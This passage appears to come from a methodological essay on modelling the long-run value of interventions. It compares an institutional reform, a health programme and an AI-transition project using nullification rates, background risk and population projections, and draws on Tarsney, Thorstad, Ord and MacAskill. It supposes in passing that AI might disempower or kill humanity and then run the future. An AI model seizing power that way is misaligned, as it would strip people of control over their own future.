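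The transition project never overtakes the reform. After the transition, the reform is worth 0.045/r1 and the transition project 0.001/r1, so the reform's later value is 45 times as large whatever r1 is. Two people who disagree about r1 will therefore agree on which project has the larger later value, if each applies a single r1 to both projects.

A higher yearly value for the transition project could change that. The example sets the yearly value to 1 for both projects, but an AI takeover would affect far more lives than most reforms do. If the difference the transition project makes were worth 100 units a year instead, the project's later value would be about twice the reform's.

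### A separate rate for each project

Reforms and work to prevent extinction probably shouldn't share a nullification rate. Tarsney suggests that reducing existential risk may do more good than reforming institutions or changing social values, because the effects of a reform are easier to undo and easier to achieve later if the first attempt fails. The nullification rate may therefore be much higher for a reform than for work to prevent extinction.

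Tarsney also separates the inputs that depend on the intervention from those that don't. Anyone applying his model to a new project has to re-estimate the nullification rate, the change in probability and the yearly values, but can keep the density of stars and the speed of space settlement. In the model with a transition, the arrival time T and any time limit are the same for every project, while r0, q, v0 and v1 have to be estimated for each one. So does r1, except for the part that is c, the yearly chance of catastrophe, which all projects share.

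If the reform has an r1 of 1% a year and the transition project has an r1 of one in a million, the transition project is worth 1,000 units, the health programme 63 and the reform 14. The reform therefore ranks last, though it ranked first by a wide margin at a common rate of one in a million.

If the transition project's rate stays at one in a million, the reform ranks above the health programme when the reform's rate is below 0.084%, as before, and above the transition project only when it is below one in 22,000. If the reform's rate instead stays at 1%, the transition project ranks first when its own rate is below one in 63,000 and last when it is above one in 14,000. When both rates are low, the reform ranks above the transition project only if its rate is less than about 45 times the transition project's. An analyst who has no idea what either rate is may still have a view about that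 ratio.

### Could AI make a reform as durable as survival?

In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill argues that institutions enforced by AI could last about as long as extinction would. He thinks the founders of the United States may already have had an effect this lasting. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived and gained influence for about 250 years. If the United States builds superintelligence first, and the institutions that AI then enforces rest on the same values, the founders will have steered the very long-term future.

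Even a small chance of such lock-in puts the reform back in first place. Suppose the reform's rate is one in a million if AI locks it in and 1% otherwise, while the transition project is worth 1,000 either way. The reform is worth more than the health programme if the chance of lock-in is above 0.11%, and more than the transition project if it is above 2.2%. MacAskill's estimate implies a roughly one-in-three chance of a settled future, which is well above both thresholds.

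That calculation keeps q at 0.05 even when AI locks institutions in, but the people who set up a permanent order may have little reason to keep an old reform. If q under lock-in is instead 0.002, which is the middle estimate for the cage ban, the reform beats the transition project only if the chance of lock-in exceeds 55%. If q is 0.001, the transition project is better even if lock-in is certain.

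MacAskill's argument shows that some institutions could become extremely durable, but a funder needs to know whether this reform would be part of such an institution. The American constitution is also a favourable example, since it was still in force when advanced AI became a prospect, and most constitutions of its age were not. Tarsney's ordering therefore seems the right default. A model should give a reform a nullification rate as low as the transition project's only if someone can explain how the reform's content would get into the rules that AI enforces, and why a world without the reform would not adopt it later.

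### A checklist of faults

Most of the faults in a finished model are easy to find by changing one input and watching the result. A reviewer can look for these signs:

| Fault | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| One r1 for every intervention | With constant yearly values, the later values of two projects have the same ratio at every r1 |
| An extinction rate used as a nullification rate | Setting the risk of extinction to zero makes a law last for ever |
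| Positive nullifying events left out | No input describes how the same result might come about without the project |
| AI work exempted from nullification | Raising r1 lowers the value of every long-lasting project except work on AI |
| Long-run effects counted for only one side | q is exactly zero for the rival project and a hopeful guess for the favourite |
| Background risk ignored | The only danger in the model is the one that the project reduces |
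| Cumulative risk with no yearly rate | The analyst multiplies a change in the chance of a good future by the longest future possible |
| Capacity used as a forecast of population | The yearly value depends on how many people a place could hold |
| A headline number without its r1 | A reader can't recalculate the result at ten times the rate |

AI's arrival also belongs in the model only once, as an earlier example with Clancy's rates showed.

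### Extinction rates and positive nullifying events

Using an extinction rate for a reform can produce a very large error. If an analyst sets r1 to a post-transition extinction risk of one in a million a year, but the reform really fades at 1%, the reform appears to be worth 45,000 units instead of 14. Leaving out positive nullifying events causes a smaller error. If the 1% consists of 0.2% for repeal and 0.8% for later passage, as in the earlier example, counting only repeal gives 32 units.

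The same omission may be harmless in work on extinction. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad leaves these events out. He treats Tarsney's nullification rate as an extinction rate and assumes that no other civilisation could replace humanity, which he notes is favourable to longtermism.

Tarsney thinks we can safely assume that replacements arise at a rate of no more than one in a million a year. That is less than 1% of 0.000135, the rate below which pandemic research beats public health in his model if people settle the stars, so leaving replacements out hardly affects that threshold. Leaving them out matters more at lower rates. For example, if the transition project works by preventing extinction and its r1 of one in a million covers only catastrophes, adding replacements at the same rate would halve its value to 500 units.

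Nobody can estimate that addition well. Tarsney cites work by Anders Sandberg and colleagues in which plausible rates for the appearance of intelligent civilisations span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

### Work on AI needs a rate too

MacAskill gives a reason not to exempt AI safety from nullification, even if it seems to determine everything that comes afterwards. If AI disempowered or killed humanity, it would probably go on to build a growing civilisation. Preventing an AI takeover therefore mostly changes who runs the future, and the work is valuable only if a future run by humans would be better than one run by AI. MacAskill expects most readers to think it would be, but he sees no strong reason to trust that judgement while refusing to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future.

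So in the model, the transition project has its own versions of repeal and later passage. A civilisation run by humans might come to have values as bad as those of the AI it avoided, or one run by AI might come to treat its members and other beings as well as humans would have. Either change would nullify the project, so r1 should include the yearly chance of each, along with c. The yearly value, v1, should likewise be the difference in value between a future run by humans and one run by AI. It would be the whole value of civilisation only if the alternative were an empty universe.

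The analyst has to say whether the 0.001 already allows for the safeguards becoming obsolete. If it instead describes how much they would help today, and they lose relevance at the 35% a year used earlier, the project is worth only 30 units at an r1 of one in a million, less than half as much as the health programme.

The health programme's q also needs checking, because exactly zero may be too low. In comparing biosecurity with health charities, Thorstad calls it a "strong concession" to ignore the charities' long-run benefits, since better health also contributes to economic development. If 0.03% of the health programme's remaining effect survived the transition, was worth 10 units a year and faded at one in a million a year, the programme would be worth about 1,170 units, more than the transition project. Both a positive q for the health programme and the figure of 0.001 for the safeguards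 are speculative.

### Background risk

Thorstad's paper describes three faults in calculations about existential risk, all of which can occur in a model of the transition. The most important here is ignoring background risk, the dangers that a project does nothing about.

His example is an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion on biosecurity. They assume the money would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%, and that such a catastrophe would destroy 10^16 life-years, based on a population of ten billion over a million years. In one of their models, the risk is between 0.005% and 0.014% a century. The cost per life-year is then $18 to $50, below the benchmark of about $100 for the best health charities.

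But a world saved from a pandemic might still be destroyed by a war. Write b for the biological risk per century and r for the total risk. If the spending reduces b by 1% in the present century only, Thorstad finds that it adds

10^12 · 0.01b / r

life-years, where 10^12 is the number of life-years in a century. This has the same form as q·v1/r1. The 0.01b is the change in the chance of survival, and r covers every danger that remains. With r at 20% a century, the expected future is about four centuries long instead of ten thousand, and a life-year costs $35,000 to $100,000. With r at 1%, it costs $1,800 to $5,000.

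Thorstad's formula also gives a break-even rate, which he doesn't calculate. At the higher biological risk, biosecurity at least matches the health charities if the total risk is below about 0.056% a century, or one in 180,000 a year.

Background risk reduces value most for projects that would otherwise last longest. Suppose the transition project's rate of one in a million covers only the ways in which AI safeguards could later fail, and other catastrophes happen at a rate of one in 10,000 a year. Including those catastrophes cuts the project's value from 1,000 units to 10, but leaves the reform, whose own rate is 1%, at 14. This added risk, which none of the three projects was meant to address, changes the order to the health programme, the reform and then the transition project.

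### Cumulative risk and a low rate in disguise

Thorstad also criticises estimates that give the change in cumulative risk (the chance that a catastrophe ever happens) but not the risk in each period. His example comes from Nick Bostrom, who imagines a billion people living on Earth for another billion years. That would make 10^16 future lives, so cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in 100 million, would be worth at least 100 million lives.

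The calculation for this seemingly tiny cut assumes that humanity is likely to last a billion years if it avoids the danger in question. Even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires an average risk below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, around 100,000 times higher. People alive today can reduce this century's risk, but they have much less control over the risk a thousand centuries from now.

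In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Toby Ord objects that the alleged mistakes are disagreements about modelling assumptions, not mathematical errors. He also points out that the project doesn't have to cause the fall in risk. There only has to be some chance that risk falls anyway, and he thinks one in a million would be enough. Relatives of the nautilus have survived for 500 million years, so very low extinction rates do occur in nature.

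Ord is right that a project can be valuable because of a low rate that it did nothing to bring about. In the model, the project determines q but not r1. But a one-in-a-million chance of humanity reaching the billion-year future is too small to support Bostrom's figure. With that chance, cutting this century's risk by one in 100 million adds only about 100 expected lives from that future, instead of 100 million. (Ord's own estimate of the chance is much higher.) Thorstad's complaint therefore holds as a point about reporting, because readers who see only the cut in risk can't tell that most of the value depends on the rate.

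Ord makes a similar reply about biosecurity. Even a one in 400 chance that humanity lasts as long as the nautilus makes the expected future longer than the million years that Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. He adds that a better criticism would be that such estimates may be right on average but get much of their value from the extreme tail. Removing the lowest rates and recalculating, as in the earlier test of the cage ban, would show how much a ranking depends on that tail.

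*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), also rejects Thorstad's conclusion. It starts from the possibility of a future with as many as 10^52 people. With a starting number that large, corrections of three or four orders of magnitude can't reverse the comparison with a health charity, but they can still reverse a comparison between two long-lasting projects, as the three-way example shows.

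### How many people will there be?

The remaining fault on Thorstad's list concerns the yearly value. Longtermists often estimate the future population from how many people a planet or galaxy could support, whereas demographers project it from how many children people will have. Demographers expect the population to peak this century and then shrink. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born.

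A shrinking population has the same effect as a higher r1. At 1.66 births per woman, each generation is about 17% smaller than the last, or roughly 0.6% a year. If the transition project's yearly value shrank at that rate, the project would be worth 0.001/(r1 + 0.006), which is less than 0.2 units however low r1 is.

The projection is weak evidence about a world after the transition, because it extrapolates from societies without transformative AI. Thorstad accepts that digital minds designed to value expansion might fill much more of the available space than humans would. But an analyst who relies on digital minds should say so, because the result then depends on how many there are and how much they matter morally.

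Even a population that expands may do so slowly. Tarsney assumes that people settle space at 10% of the speed of light. Thorstad instead assumes that each new colony takes a thousand years to mature before it sends settlers to a star five light years away, which cuts the speed to 0.5%. The nullification rate below which Tarsney's pandemic research beats public health then falls from 0.000135 to 0.0000145 per year. At any given date, settlers have reached an 8,000th of the volume they would have reached at Tarsney's speed, but the threshold falls only about tenfold because value depends on the fourth power of the rate.

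### What to report

A reader of the finished model needs enough information to replace the analyst's r1 with their own. A good example to follow is Tarsney's table of results, which includes the break-even rate and the time by which 99% of the value has arrived.

For the institutional reform, a similar table might look like this, with the health programme worth 63 units and the transition project worth 1,000:

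| Reform's r1 | Value | Share arising after the transition | Time until 99% of the value has arrived | Place among the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 14 | 32% | 360 years | Last |
| 0.1% | 55 | 83% | 4,400 years | Last |
| 0.01% | 462 | 98% | 46,000 years | Second |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4,530 | 99.8% | 460,000 years | First |
| 1 in a million | about 45,000 | more than 99.9% | 4.6 million years | First |

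The share of value that arises after the transition shows how much of the estimate depends on q and r1, for which there is little or no data. A reader who distrusts both can exclude that share and compare the rest, which is 9.5 units for the reform, 63 for the health programme and zero for the transition project.

The report should give a break-even rate for each alternative, because these rates can differ widely. The reform has to fade more slowly than 0.084% a year to beat the health programme, and more slowly than about 0.0045% a year to beat the transition project. The second figure depends on the transition project's own rate, so the report has to state that rate too. If the yearly value grows, the report also has to state the time limit.

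It helps to also report how long the reform must last before the choice is clear. The reform's expected value passes the health programme's 63 units after about 1,270 years if r1 is 0.01%, and after about 1,200 years if r1 is one in a million. A funder choosing between the two therefore doesn't need to believe anything about the world millions of years from now, even though nearly all of the larger total comes from that period.

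An average also may not show how rarely a project makes a difference. Rethink Priorities' cost-effectiveness model simulates success and failure separately, instead of multiplying every result by the chance of success, so users can see how often the money achieves nothing. If neither the reform nor the transition project can do harm, the reform has a 95.5% chance of making no difference after the transition, and the transition project has a 99.9% chance.

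Finally, the report should list what the model leaves out. Rethink Priorities' model compares work on health, animal welfare and existential risk, and lets users set the yearly risk of extinction for different periods. It doesn't cover projects to improve institutional decision-making or to extend moral concern to more beings. A funder could use it to compare projects like the health programme and the transition project, but would have to value the reform separately. Rethink Priorities calls the model inadequate for definitive comparisons.

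Thorstad warns that if earlier calculations missed the three important factors he identifies, later ones have probably missed others. A model that passes every test in the checklist could therefore still omit something that would change the ranking of interventions.
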